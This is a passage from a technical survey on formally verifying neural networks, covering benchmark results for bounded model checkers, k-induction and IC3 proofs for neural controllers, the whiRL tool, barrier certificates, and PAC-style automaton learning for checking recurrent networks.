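| Type of program | Programs | CBMC correct (incorrect) | ESBMC correct | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 16% |
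| Networks with a limited slope | 108 | 55 | 16 | 10% |
| Networks built from Boolean formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 8% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 | 7% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 6% |
| Reinforcement-learning networks | 296 | 80 | 0 | 3% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The single layers have at most ten inputs, while the reinforcement-learning networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. The average for the reinforcement-learning networks is 3% because CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs and the other seven tools solved none.

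The networks built from Boolean formulas show how much work floating-point arithmetic adds for the solver. Manino and colleagues turn each Boolean variable into an input between 0 and 1 and require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. Further ReLUs represent "and" and "or". Finding an input that violates the network's property is then equivalent to satisfying the original formula. ESBMC solved all 12 of these programs with five variables, four with eight variables, and none of the larger ones. A formula with eight variables has only 256 possible assignments, but the solver can't simply try them, because each input is a 32-bit number and the solver has to derive that only 0 and 1 are allowed.

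### An explicit-state tool on the same programs

Bounded and explicit model checking can be compared on the same files using DIVINE, which *Model Checking C++ Programs* (2021) classifies as an explicit-state model checker. DIVINE translates the program into intermediate code with a standard compiler, then runs that code in a virtual machine designed for verification (*From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back*, 2018). *SMT Queries Decomposition and Caching in Semi-Symbolic Model Checking* (2017) points out that a purely explicit search creates a new state for every possible input value, so one unrestricted 32-bit input leads to about four billion states.

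DIVINE gave nine correct verdicts, five on single layers and four on activation functions. It ran out of time on 390 programs and out of memory on 152, as one would expect from a search that stores states one by one. But it answered "unknown" on another 361, and unsupported features seem a more likely explanation for these than the number of states. The comparison also depends on the competition version of DIVINE enumerating the inputs rather than grouping them symbolically. The results are consistent with a large advantage for bounded model checking on floating-point code, but they can't be used to measure that advantage.

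It also does not contradict the good results of enumeration on the ACAS Xu networks. There, rounding had reduced the inputs to fewer than a million combinations, and the checker ran the network directly instead of interpreting its code in a virtual machine.

### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

Manino and colleagues also ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the same 912 programs.

| Version | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
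|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 110 | 170 | 166 | 211 | 421 | 436 | 162 | 231 | 114 |
| Incorrect | 83 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 315 | 295 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC gave by far the most correct verdicts, but they contained a programming error in k-induction, a technique for extending bounded checks to runs of any length. The error made them declare programs safe without justification. The 2022 version gave this verdict 584 times and was wrong in 234 cases. A program that always printed "safe" would have given 450 correct verdicts, more than either version.

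The developers did not notice the error until they had NeuroCodeBench 1.0, the first edition of the benchmark, even though ESBMC regularly took part in a competition with tens of thousands of programs. The 2024 version of ESBMC made no errors on the 912 programs, but solved fewer than half as many as its predecessor. The number of correct verdicts rose to 231 in 2025, but ESBMC also declared ten unsafe programs safe that year. In 2026, the number fell to 114, and ESBMC timed out on the other 798 programs.

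## Controllers that run for many steps: bounded search and proofs without a bound

A bounded search can completely cover a single pass through a network, but a controller in a closed loop keeps running, and each step adds another copy of the network to the formula. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking t consecutive runs of a network with n neurons amounts to checking one network with t·n neurons. The worst-case running time therefore rises from about 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ.

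In the example loop, three variables describe the first state. Each step adds four variables (h₁, h₂, h₃ and y) and the network's 24 clauses. The new x₂ and x₃ are copies of the old x₁ and x₂, so they need no new variables. The violation from (−,+,+) takes two steps, so finding it requires 11 variables and 48 network clauses.

From (+,+,+), the formula is unsatisfiable for every number of steps. A check of 1,000 steps would need 4,003 variables and 24,000 network clauses, and it would still not cover step 1,001.

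### A violation at step 51

Violations can appear late in practice too. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, checked neural controllers for an inverted pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite. Two numbers describe the state of each system, such as the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. One can cut its input plane into polygons so that, inside each polygon, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The simulated environments are linear in the same sense, so a whole step of the closed loop is piecewise linear as well. To find all the states that can follow a given set, the program does the following:

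1. Cut the set along the borders of the polygons.
2. Apply each polygon's linear function to the corners of the piece inside it.
3. Fill in the shape between the moved corners.

The result is the exact set of next states. If it doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the program repeats the calculation from the new set. This calculation is the image computation of symbolic model checking, with polygons instead of BDDs.

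Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this method with the dedicated verifier Reluplex, which needs a new query for each number of steps and cannot reuse work from earlier queries. They gave each method one hour per controller.

| Controller | Steps checked with exact sets | Steps checked with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The program found the pendulum violation after about 30 minutes. A search limited to 50 steps would have found nothing wrong with this controller.

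The violation is probably less severe than the paper's wording suggests. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe an unsafe pendulum as one that dips below the horizontal or moves too fast, but in their formula an angle or velocity above 0.5 is already unsafe. If the angle is in radians, 0.5 is only about 29 degrees from upright. They also replaced the network's hyperbolic tangents with a piecewise-linear approximation, so the result concerns the modified controller.

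We can infer little about current verifiers from the comparison with Reluplex, and the exact method benefits greatly from having only two state variables. Fixed horizons remain common, however. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a method for larger nonlinear systems and defines safety over a chosen number of steps T. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, tools that approximate the reachable states cannot give guarantees over unlimited time because their errors compound from step to step.

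### Proofs for runs of any length

A proof for all time has to use some pattern that repeats. In k-induction, the proof has two parts:

- The first k states of every run are good.
- Any k consecutive good states, wherever they occur, are followed by a good state.

Together, the two parts cover every step of an endless run. The first part is an ordinary bounded check. The second is harder to prove because it does not mention the initial states.

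Suppose the example loop starts at (+,+,+) and the property is that x₃ is never −. The first part holds for every k, because the loop stays where it is. The second part depends on k:

- With k = 1 it fails. The state (+,−,+) is good, but the next state, (+,+,−), is bad.
- With k = 2 it fails again. The states (−,+,+) and (−,−,+) are both good, but (−,−,−) follows.
- With k = 3 it holds. To extend the previous failure backwards, some state would have to step to (−,+,+). None does, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal after a step. The only way to have three good states in a row is to stay at (+,+,+).

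Both failures involve states that the loop can never reach from (+,+,+). The property may therefore still be true when the second part fails, and the usual response is to try a larger k. In a finite system, requiring the k states to be distinct guarantees that every true property can be proved with a large enough k. There is no such guarantee when the states consist of real numbers.

An inductive invariant can avoid the need for the larger k. It is a set of states that contains every initial state and no bad state, and that no step leaves. For the example loop, "all three values are +" is such a set. The loop starts there, x₃ is + there, and the only step leads back to the same state. Checking the invariant takes one copy of the network, compared with three for k-induction.

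The property "x₃ is +" alone is too weak to be an invariant because it admits states such as (+,−,+). Adding "x₁ and x₂ are +" makes the claim stronger but easier to prove. Finding the right addition is difficult. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) notes that the general problem of finding useful invariants is undecidable.

Property-directed reachability, also known as IC3, builds an invariant from the reasons why bad states are out of reach. For each number of steps i, it keeps a description of a set that contains every state reachable within i steps and possibly others. On the example loop, it could proceed like this:

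1. A good state can step to a bad one only if x₂ is −. No single step from the start makes x₂ negative, so the algorithm adds "x₂ = +" to the description for one step.
2. For two steps, x₂ could become − if x₁ were − one step earlier. No single step from the start makes x₁ negative either, so the algorithm adds "x₁ = +".
3. The descriptions for one step and two steps are now both "all three values are +". Since they are equal, no step leads out of this set, and the proof is complete.

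Each IC3 query covers only one step and so needs only one copy of the network, which would be a considerable advantage for neural controllers. It is unclear whether anyone has applied IC3 to one. Amir and colleagues use k-induction and a different search for invariants. One likely obstacle is that IC3 has to turn a single dangerous state into a short condition that excludes many other states as well. With Boolean variables, it can drop some of them from the description of the state. There is no equally simple rule for a network with dozens of real-valued inputs.

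### Liveness and endless loops

All of these proofs concern safety. In a finite system, a liveness property fails when a run can enter a loop without reaching a good state. A bounded search can look for such a run by requiring that no state is good and that the last state equals an earlier one.

In the example loop, the property "x₃ eventually becomes −" is false from (+,+,+), and the counterexample is (+,+,+) followed by itself. The property is true from (−,+,+), since x₃ becomes − after two steps.

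When states are real numbers, a violation can continue forever without repeating a state. For example, a value that halves at every step keeps getting closer to zero but never reaches it. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop search cannot find such violations.

A ranking function can prove liveness by giving every state a number that must decrease until the goal is reached. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes methods that train networks to represent such functions and then use a solver to check them for every state. In the example loop, (−,+,+) could have rank 2, (−,−,+) rank 1, and (−,−,−) rank 0.

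Another method is to prove that k consecutive states without the goal are impossible. If x₁ is −, the example loop can never have three consecutive states with x₃ = +, so x₃ must become − within two steps. This proves more than liveness because it also sets a deadline, so the method cannot prove a liveness property that is true but has no fixed deadline.

Requiring a robot to "eventually" visit a room can also mean either that it must visit at least once or that it must keep returning, a distinction Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) make in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. The two requirements are equivalent when a run can start in any state, because the rest of a run after a visit is itself a possible run and must contain another visit.

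### whiRL: bounded search on learned network controllers

Eliyahu and colleagues implemented these ideas in a tool called whiRL and applied it to three controllers for computer systems. All three were trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

- Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It has 48 hidden neurons and 30 inputs, which are three measurements for each of its last ten decisions.
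- Pensieve chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a video. It has 384 neurons.
- DeepRM decides which waiting job a computing cluster should run next. It has 20 neurons.

These networks are small because engineers had already condensed the raw data into a few meaningful inputs. Eliyahu and colleagues consider this the main reason verification is feasible. They still had to replace Aurora's hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs and retrain it, and make Pensieve and DeepRM always pick the highest-scoring action instead of choosing at random.

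In whiRL, a state is one complete input to the network. Aurora's next state drops the oldest measurements, shifts the others by one place and adds new ones. The example loop works the same way, since x₂ and x₃ hold earlier values of x₁. This overlap between consecutive states considerably reduces the number of runs the solver must check.

The new measurements depend on the rest of the internet, which nobody can model exactly, so whiRL allows more responses than a real computer network might produce. If it finds no violation up to a given depth, none exists up to that depth, but a counterexample may include a response that could not occur.

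whiRL passes the copies of the network to the dedicated verifier Marabou as one large network. Here k is the number of copies.

| Controller | Property | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it does not keep its rate unchanged forever | up to 10 | no violation |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it eventually raises its rate | 2 | violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy data loss, it lowers its rate at once | 1 | violated |
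| Aurora | Under heavy data loss, it eventually lowers its rate | up to 8 | no violation |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, it does not stay at the lowest quality | 2 to 8 | violated |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads, it does not stay above the lowest quality | 2 to 8 | no violation |
| DeepRM | Four rules about when to start a job and when to wait | 1 | three violated |

"Excellent conditions" means that no data are lost and delays are within about 1% of their minimum. In the counterexample to the second property, Aurora keeps lowering its rate under these conditions until it reaches its minimum rate, and then stays there.

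Checking the fourth property took seconds for up to three copies, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven and eight. With nine copies, the tool exceeded the 24-hour limit.

The Pensieve properties needed a different formula. One of the network's inputs is the number of video segments left, which falls with every step, so no state can repeat and there are no loops to find. Eliyahu and colleagues instead looked for k consecutive states without the desired behaviour, which they call a violation of "bounded liveness". The longest counterexample to the first Pensieve property is a 36-second video in which every segment after the first arrives at the lowest quality, even though the connection could have supported a higher one.

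The DeepRM results and the third Aurora property involve only one copy of the network, so they are single-pass checks. The paper is inconsistent about which DeepRM rule holds. It names the rule for a half-used cluster with five small jobs waiting, but describes the one for an empty cluster with a single large job.

Eliyahu and colleagues also repeated the checks during training. Aurora already satisfied the first and fourth properties after the first of seven training episodes, but it never satisfied the other two. They suspect the reward penalises a few kinds of bad behaviour so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid them, while longer training does little for the rest. If so, the designers would have to change the reward or override the network in certain situations to fix the violations.

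### whiRL 2.0: proofs without a time limit

The first version of whiRL could not prove any of the long-run properties for all time. Amir and colleagues added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. The new version alternates between searching for a violation and attempting a proof, and increases k if neither succeeds. For liveness, it checks whether k consecutive states without the desired behaviour are impossible.

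In the clearest success, the tool used k = 5 and proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora always eventually lowers its rate under heavy data loss. The earlier search had used up to eight copies of the network without proving or disproving this. A proof for endless runs can therefore need fewer copies than a long bounded search, provided the behaviour has a short repeating pattern.

Another Aurora result conflicts with the earlier paper. Eliyahu and colleagues reported a run in which Aurora repeatedly fails to raise its rate in excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues report a proof, found within seconds, that Aurora cannot fail this way twice in a row. The two results cannot both be right for the same network and the same allowed inputs.

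Amir and colleagues do not mention the conflict. They may have used a newly trained network, or they may have proved the weaker property that Aurora does not keep its rate unchanged. The second explanation would fit their statement that whiRL 1.0 could not settle the two properties they proved, because the weaker property was one of the two liveness properties it had left open for Aurora. Running their network on the states of the earlier counterexample would show whether that counterexample still applies.

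For Pensieve, whiRL 2.0 proved the slow-download property with k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The formal version is narrow because it sets the last eight download times to the same value, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, and rules out only the highest quality. The earlier paper's property was stricter and ruled out every quality above the lowest.

Amir and colleagues left DeepRM's inputs for processor and memory use unrestricted. They proved within seconds that, if all five waiting jobs are identical, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even when the cluster is full and no job can start. The earlier counterexamples for a full cluster were therefore typical of the network's behaviour, and DeepRM had apparently learned to favour one position in the queue. This proof, too, involves only a single pass.

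whiRL 2.0 also has a partly automatic search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user chooses a condition on the inputs and a type of output, and the tool finds the tipping point by binary search. For example, it asks whether Aurora can ever lower its rate by more than a certain amount in excellent conditions, and then adjusts the amount until it has found the worst case to the desired precision. This takes seconds. In the examples given, the search looks only at the inputs and outputs of the network and never at a step of the loop. The results are useful bounds, but they are not inductive invariants in the sense used above.

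The search showed that networks that look equally good in training can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, then looked for cases of heavy data loss in which each version fails to lower its rate. For some versions, failure depended on how much the loss measurements varied, and for others on how high they were.

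More recent work on these controllers again checks single decisions, but over more inputs. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies, including whiRL, checked properties around particular inputs that an expert had to choose. Their tool, diffRL, compares two runs of the same network on related inputs from a whole operating range. For example, it can check whether a higher loss rate ever makes Aurora send faster. This property is a form of consistency, and checking it for a single decision requires two copies of the network. Checking it over k steps would presumably require 2k copies.

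### Turning an endless run into a single-pass check

An engineer who understands the environment can often supply the invariant by hand. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) illustrates this with a car whose position p must stay above zero. A controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. Suppose it may choose only velocities for which

p + Tv > 0

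Until the next decision, the car's position lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the position is still positive at that decision. The same argument applies to every later decision, so the car is safe forever.

This argument covers every controller that obeys the rule. If a network f chooses the velocity from the position, we still need to check that p + T·f(p) > 0 for every allowed p. That is a safety property of a single pass, which dedicated verifiers can handle. VerSAILLE makes this connection systematically. According to *Vancomycert*, it turns a rule proved safe in a proof assistant into a specification for the network, and its developers demonstrated it on airborne collision avoidance.

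If nobody can write down a suitable rule, a program can search for a barrier certificate, a function B that gives each state a number. B must be at most zero in every initial state and above zero in every unsafe state, and it must not increase from one step to the next. If a run starts with B at or below zero, B stays there, so the states with B ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check such conditions with α,β-CROWN, another dedicated verifier.

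The requirement that B never increases can be too strict, just as "x₃ is +" was too weak to prove with k = 1. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a weaker set of conditions with a small number ε:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε in every unsafe state.
- B increases by at most ε in one step wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
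- After k steps, B is no higher than it was at the start, wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

If a run starts with B ≤ 0, B can rise to at most (k − 1)ε during the next k − 1 steps, which is too low for the run to be unsafe. At step k, B is at or below zero again, so the same argument applies from there. With k = 1, these are the ordinary conditions.

In this work the neural network is the certificate B, and the systems being checked contain no neural controller. The program trains a small network on sampled states and passes it to an SMT solver, which looks for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it and some nearby points to the training data and tries again. The system's equations are partly unknown, so the program reconstructs them from a single noise-free run of five to seven states and a list of terms that might occur.

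| System | k | Hidden neurons | Training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| System with exponential and trigonometric terms | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All three systems have two state variables and use ε = 0.1. For the pendulum, the text gives eight rounds but a caption mentions only one retraining.

None of the three certificates satisfies the ordinary conditions with k = 1. Another function might satisfy them, so this does not show that the weaker conditions were necessary, though Wooding and colleagues take it as evidence that they were. They also report that the weaker conditions generally needed fewer training rounds, but give no figures.

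The claim of safety for all time has a more serious problem. The solver checks the conditions only for states whose two coordinates lie between −2 and 2, and the proof assumes that runs never leave this square, but by the published equations some do. The polynomial system moves from the initial state (0.5, −2) to (0.1, −2.8) in one step. The pendulum's velocity grows by a factor of about 1.9 per step, so a run that starts with velocity −1.5 reaches about −2.85 after one step. The certificates do not cover these runs after they leave the square. Closing the gap would require checking a larger region that no run can leave, or counting leaving the square as a violation.

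## On-the-fly model checking: building only the states that are needed

On-the-fly model checking checks a property while it builds the state space. It computes a state's successors only when the search reaches that state, and it stops at the first violation. A violation may involve only a few states, so the checker may find one without building the rest. A proof that a controller is safe still has to account for every state the system can reach.

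On-the-fly model checking is a way of scheduling the work, so most of the other methods can use it. The explicit search with a queue already works on the fly. A BDD-based checker does too if it checks each new set for bad states before computing the next, as does a bounded checker that raises the bound k one step at a time.

On the example loop started at (−,+,+), the explicit search found the bad state after building three of the eight states, which are all the loop can reach from there. If the loop starts at (+,−,+) instead, the next state, (+,+,−), is bad. The checker therefore stops early, after building two states, and never builds (+,+,+), which the loop would have reached next.

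The checker can also build the product of the system with an automaton for the negated property on the fly. For "the loop always eventually returns to a good state", the product has 8 × 2 = 16 states. Starting from (−,+,+), the checker needs only four of them to find the cycle at (−,−,−) that violates the property.

If the property holds, the checker finds no violation to stop at and has to visit every reachable state of the product. *Model checking deep neural networks* likewise claims early results only when the property fails. The product can still be smaller than the system, because the checker drops a run as soon as it can no longer violate the property. For example, if a property concerns only runs that start with x₁ = +, the checker discards the other four starting states immediately.

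### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Among neural networks, on-the-fly model checking has so far been applied mainly to recurrent networks that accept or reject words. Listing all their hidden states in advance is usually impractical, so researchers learn a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) from the network's outputs. A DFA has finitely many states and exactly one next state for each state and letter, and it accepts a word if reading that word leads to an accepting state.

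Most of this work uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* asks two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given word. Running the network once answers it.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same words as the network. If not, the answer includes a word on which they differ.

L* records the membership answers in a table. Each row is labelled with the beginning of a word and each column with an ending, and the entry is 1 if the network accepts the word they form. Beginnings with identical rows have behaved alike so far, so L* treats them as the same state.

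The example network can illustrate this if it reads words made of the letters + and −. Let each new letter become x₁, while the old x₁ and x₂ move to x₂ and x₃. The memory starts as (−,−,−), and the network accepts a word if y = + at the end. L* then proceeds as follows:

1. It asks about the empty word, "+" and "−". The network accepts only "+".
2. The row for "+" differs from the row for the empty word, so "+" needs a state of its own. To find out where the steps from this state lead, L* asks about "++" (accepted) and "+−" (rejected).
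3. Every step now leads to a known row. L* proposes an automaton with two states, which accepts a word exactly when its last letter is +.

The proposal is correct, because y always equals x₁, which holds the last letter. The network's memory has eight possible values, but L* needed only five questions to find an equivalent automaton with two states. If the proposal had been wrong, L* would have added the word on which the automaton and the network differed, along with its prefixes, to the table and continued.

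### What sampling can guarantee

For the example network, the checker could answer the equivalence query exactly by comparing the two states with the eight memory values. It cannot do this when the memory consists of real numbers and it can only run the network, because there are infinitely many words to try. Instead, it usually draws random words and checks whether the network and the automaton agree on all of them.

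The resulting guarantee is known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let L be the set of words the network accepts, H the set the automaton accepts, and L ⊕ H the words on which they disagree. Words come from a probability distribution D. The guarantee is

P[ Pr(w ∈ L ⊕ H) > ε ] < δ

The inner probability is over a new word w drawn from D, and the outer one is over the random samples used in the tests. With ε = δ = 0.005, the chance of getting an automaton that is wrong on more than 0.5% of words is below 0.5%.

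The i-th equivalence test needs this many words:

mᵢ = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

To see why, suppose the automaton is wrong on more than a fraction ε of words. The chance that mᵢ random words all miss the errors is less than (1 − ε)^(mᵢ), which is at most e^(−εmᵢ) = δ/2ⁱ. Adding these chances for i = 1, 2, 3, … gives at most δ, however many tests the algorithm needs.

The guarantee depends on D. If D rarely produces long words, an automaton that is wrong on every long word can pass. A violation that an attacker could construct easily may also be so rare under D that the test is unlikely to find it.

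L* also may not finish. Some recurrent networks recognise languages that no DFA can, such as correctly nested brackets of any depth, and L* can then keep adding states forever. A variant called Bounded-L* stops at a set number of states, even if the last test found k disagreements. The error bound then becomes the largest value, over all rounds i that the limit allows, of

(εmᵢ + ln C(mᵢ, k)) / (mᵢ − k)

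where C(mᵢ, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of mᵢ. With ε = δ = 0.005, ten disagreements raise the bound from 0.5% to about 5%.

### Learning only the violations

An automaton learned for the whole network and then model-checked can be very large, and a violation found in it may not exist in the network. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) proposed learning an automaton for only the violations, that is, the words that the network accepts and the property forbids. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) strengthened the guarantees and tried the method on more networks.

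The change to L* is small. For each membership query, the program runs the network on the word, checks the word against the property, and answers "yes" only if the network accepts the word and the property forbids it. It never has to build an automaton for the property, so the property can be a context-free grammar or even another network.

If the learned automaton accepts any word, the property is certainly false, because L* creates an accepting state only after the network has accepted a forbidden word. If the automaton accepts nothing, the property holds only in the PAC sense, meaning that, with confidence 1 − δ, the forbidden words that the network accepts have a total probability of at most ε.

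The second outcome is essentially the result of random testing. Until a query finds a violation, every entry in the table is 0 and L* proposes the automaton that rejects everything. The equivalence test then draws random words (1,476 at ε = δ = 0.005) and checks them for violations. The learning algorithm contributes only after a violation has been found, when it helps to describe the other violations.

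Mayr and colleagues mostly used small LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory. Their first network learned to recognise balanced brackets from 500,000 words of up to 20 symbols, and it classified all of another 50,000 correctly. The method found no violation of the bracket grammar. At the strictest setting this took 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds to learn an automaton for the whole network. For two properties that were false, the method found a violating word in less than a second on average.

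A network for two kinds of bracket was less accurate, at 99.65% on the validation words, and the verdict depended on chance. Judging by the running times at ε = δ = 0.005, four of the five runs ended almost instantly, presumably without finding a violation, while the other took two minutes and found one. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the network's error rate of about 0.35% is within the permitted 0.5%. Most of the runs would still have misled a user who wanted to know whether any violation exists.

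Direct checking worked better than first learning an automaton for the whole network when Mayr and colleagues tested a network trained on the behaviour of a car's cruise controller. The property was that the driver can brake only after accelerating, with no other braking in between. Direct checking found no violation and took less than a second per run, while learning the whole network often hit the 200-second limit. Five of the learned automata violated the property, but the network rejected every counterexample. The researchers then drew two million random words for each of these automata and still found no real violation.

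For an online shop, learning only the violations was slower than learning the whole network. Mayr and colleagues trained the network on some forbidden sequences, such as buying with an empty shopping cart, to test whether the method would detect them. It did, finding the first violation in 0.7 to 81 seconds on average, depending on the property and the settings. Learning a full automaton of the violations took 103 to 428 seconds on average, while learning one for the whole network took 8 to 36. The violations can therefore form a more complicated language than the network's own.

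The extra time provides a more useful answer than a single counterexample. One of the automata showed that the empty-cart error could occur whenever a customer had opened a session and viewed the list of products.

In another experiment, a network classified system logs as normal or abnormal. It accepted none of the abnormal logs in a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, but the method found that the network accepted some logs containing message types that never occur in the normal training logs.

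The method can also compare two networks by learning the words on which they disagree. Two networks trained on related languages both passed the test for the same property, but they were not equivalent, since one of them rejected the empty word.

### Alternating between learning and checking

Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2021), whose work *Model checking deep neural networks* also discusses, learn an automaton for the network itself but check the property after every proposal. Their property is an automaton A that accepts all permitted words. For each proposed automaton H, the program does the following:

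1. It checks exactly whether every word that H accepts is permitted by A.
2. If some word is not, it runs the network on that word. If the network accepts it, this is a real violation and the program stops. Otherwise H was wrong, and L* uses the word to improve it.
3. If all words that H accepts are permitted, the program tests on random words whether H accepts everything the network accepts. If the test passes, it reports that the property holds, with a PAC guarantee. If it fails, L* improves H and the program returns to step 1.

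Even a rough early automaton can help locate possible violations, and the program confirms each one on the network before reporting it.

In their main experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters, trained an LSTM network on each, and checked 138 properties. They set both ε and δ to 0.0005 and limited each check to ten minutes.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of counterexample | Average runs of the network |
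|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 letters | 286,063 |
| Learning the whole network first | 444 s | 30 | 7 letters | 3,701,916 |
| Alternating | 21 s | 109 | 11 letters | 28,318 |

Learning the whole network first was by far the worst choice. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the alternating method. Random testing found 13 more violations than the alternating method, but the alternating method was over four times as fast and its counterexamples were about a tenth as long, which makes them much easier to understand.

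Short counterexamples can also reveal a pattern of errors. In one case, the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the learned automaton returned to its starting state after reading "abce". Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated "abce" up to 100 times within the word, and the network accepted every resulting word. They found such repeatable errors for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

They also checked robustness. For words, the size of a perturbation can be the number of letters that differ, or the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. A finite automaton can recognise the language of words within a given distance of an accepted word, so checking robustness means checking whether the network accepts every word in that language.

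In tests with up to five changes, the alternating method took 16 seconds on average on two simple languages, and random testing took 24. All methods declared all the networks robust, so this is a weak test of their ability to find adversarial examples. For instance, one language consisted of all words of even length, and replacing letters never changes a word's length.

The guarantee is also much weaker than robustness as defined for a single image. A word of 500 letters from a two-letter alphabet has about 258 billion neighbours within five substitutions. If the test is equally likely to sample any of them, an ε of 1% would allow more than two billion to be adversarial examples.

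### Better ways to find a disagreement

Random words can miss an automaton's errors if those errors lie in states that the words seldom reach. Muškardin and colleagues (2022) therefore used the proposed automaton to choose test words that covered its states systematically. They compared this with random PAC tests and with an earlier method that analyses the network's hidden state, using networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages. Their tests found counterexamples to automata that the other methods had accepted as correct.

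These errors show that an extracted automaton can pass its equivalence test and still differ from the network on some words. They are consistent with the PAC guarantee, which allows a small fraction of errors. The network itself misclassified some of the words Muškardin and colleagues found, so better tests of the automaton also exposed errors in the network.

One can also answer equivalence queries by looking inside the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)* groups hidden vectors into regions and compares the regions with the states of the proposed automaton. It refines the grouping only as far as the queries require, an on-the-fly approach that helps avoid state explosion. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud divide the hidden space with hyperplanes. Mayr and colleagues object that methods that inspect the hidden state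 have not come with PAC guarantees.

The choice of learning algorithm also matters if no finite automaton fits the network. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with KV. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing. But KV, which takes n rounds to learn an automaton with n states, produces many intermediate automata, so the user can stop early and keep the latest one.

### BLTL: expanding a formula block by block

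Feed-forward networks have little state space to build on the fly, but the formula can cause state explosion. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a temporal logic called BLTL. BLTL resembles ReTL, but its terms are vectors of bits, and one step of time corresponds to one block of a binarised network. The term ▷ᵏt stands for the vector that t becomes after k more blocks. As in ReTL, formulas compare such terms and can use "next" and "until".

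Robustness at an input u of n bits, with up to ε flips, becomes

∀x ∈ {0,1}ⁿ. (Σᵢ (x[i] ⊕ u[i]) ≤ ε → N(x) = N(u))

Here ⊕ is 1 if two bits differ, and N is the whole network. For consistency, Tao and colleagues use individual fairness. Two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute s must get the same output:

∀a, b ∈ {0,1}ⁿ. (aₛ ≠ bₛ ∧ aᵢ = bᵢ for all i ≠ s → N(a) = N(b))

The example network satisfies the second formula if x₂ is the sensitive attribute but not if x₁ is. In BLTL, however, "for all" covers only the vectors that the user has listed, so a formula that looks universal can concern just a sample.

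Tao and colleagues translate each formula into an automaton that reads the blocks of a network one after another. (The Büchi automata of Sälzer and colleagues, by contrast, read the digits of the inputs and outputs.) Each state is a set of formulas that still have to hold. The number of states can be exponential in the length of the formula, so Tao and colleagues build only the branches they need, using a procedure called a tableau:

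1. Replace "A and B" by the two separate formulas A and B.
2. For "A or B", try A first and store the current set, so that the search can return later and try B.
3. Replace "A until B" by "B, or else A now and 'A until B' from the next block on".
4. When only comparisons and "next" formulas are left, apply the next block to the comparisons and move on.

A false comparison ends a branch. If a branch passes the last block with nothing left to satisfy, the formula holds and the search can stop. This early stop confirms the property, unlike one in a search for bad states, which refutes it.

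The example network has two blocks, the hidden layer and the output. A tableau that checks whether (+,+,+) and (+,−,−) get the same output starts with ▷²(+,+,+) = ▷²(+,−,−). The hidden layer turns this into ▷(+,+,+) = ▷(−,+,+), and the output block turns that into + = +, which is true.

### A method for designing networks

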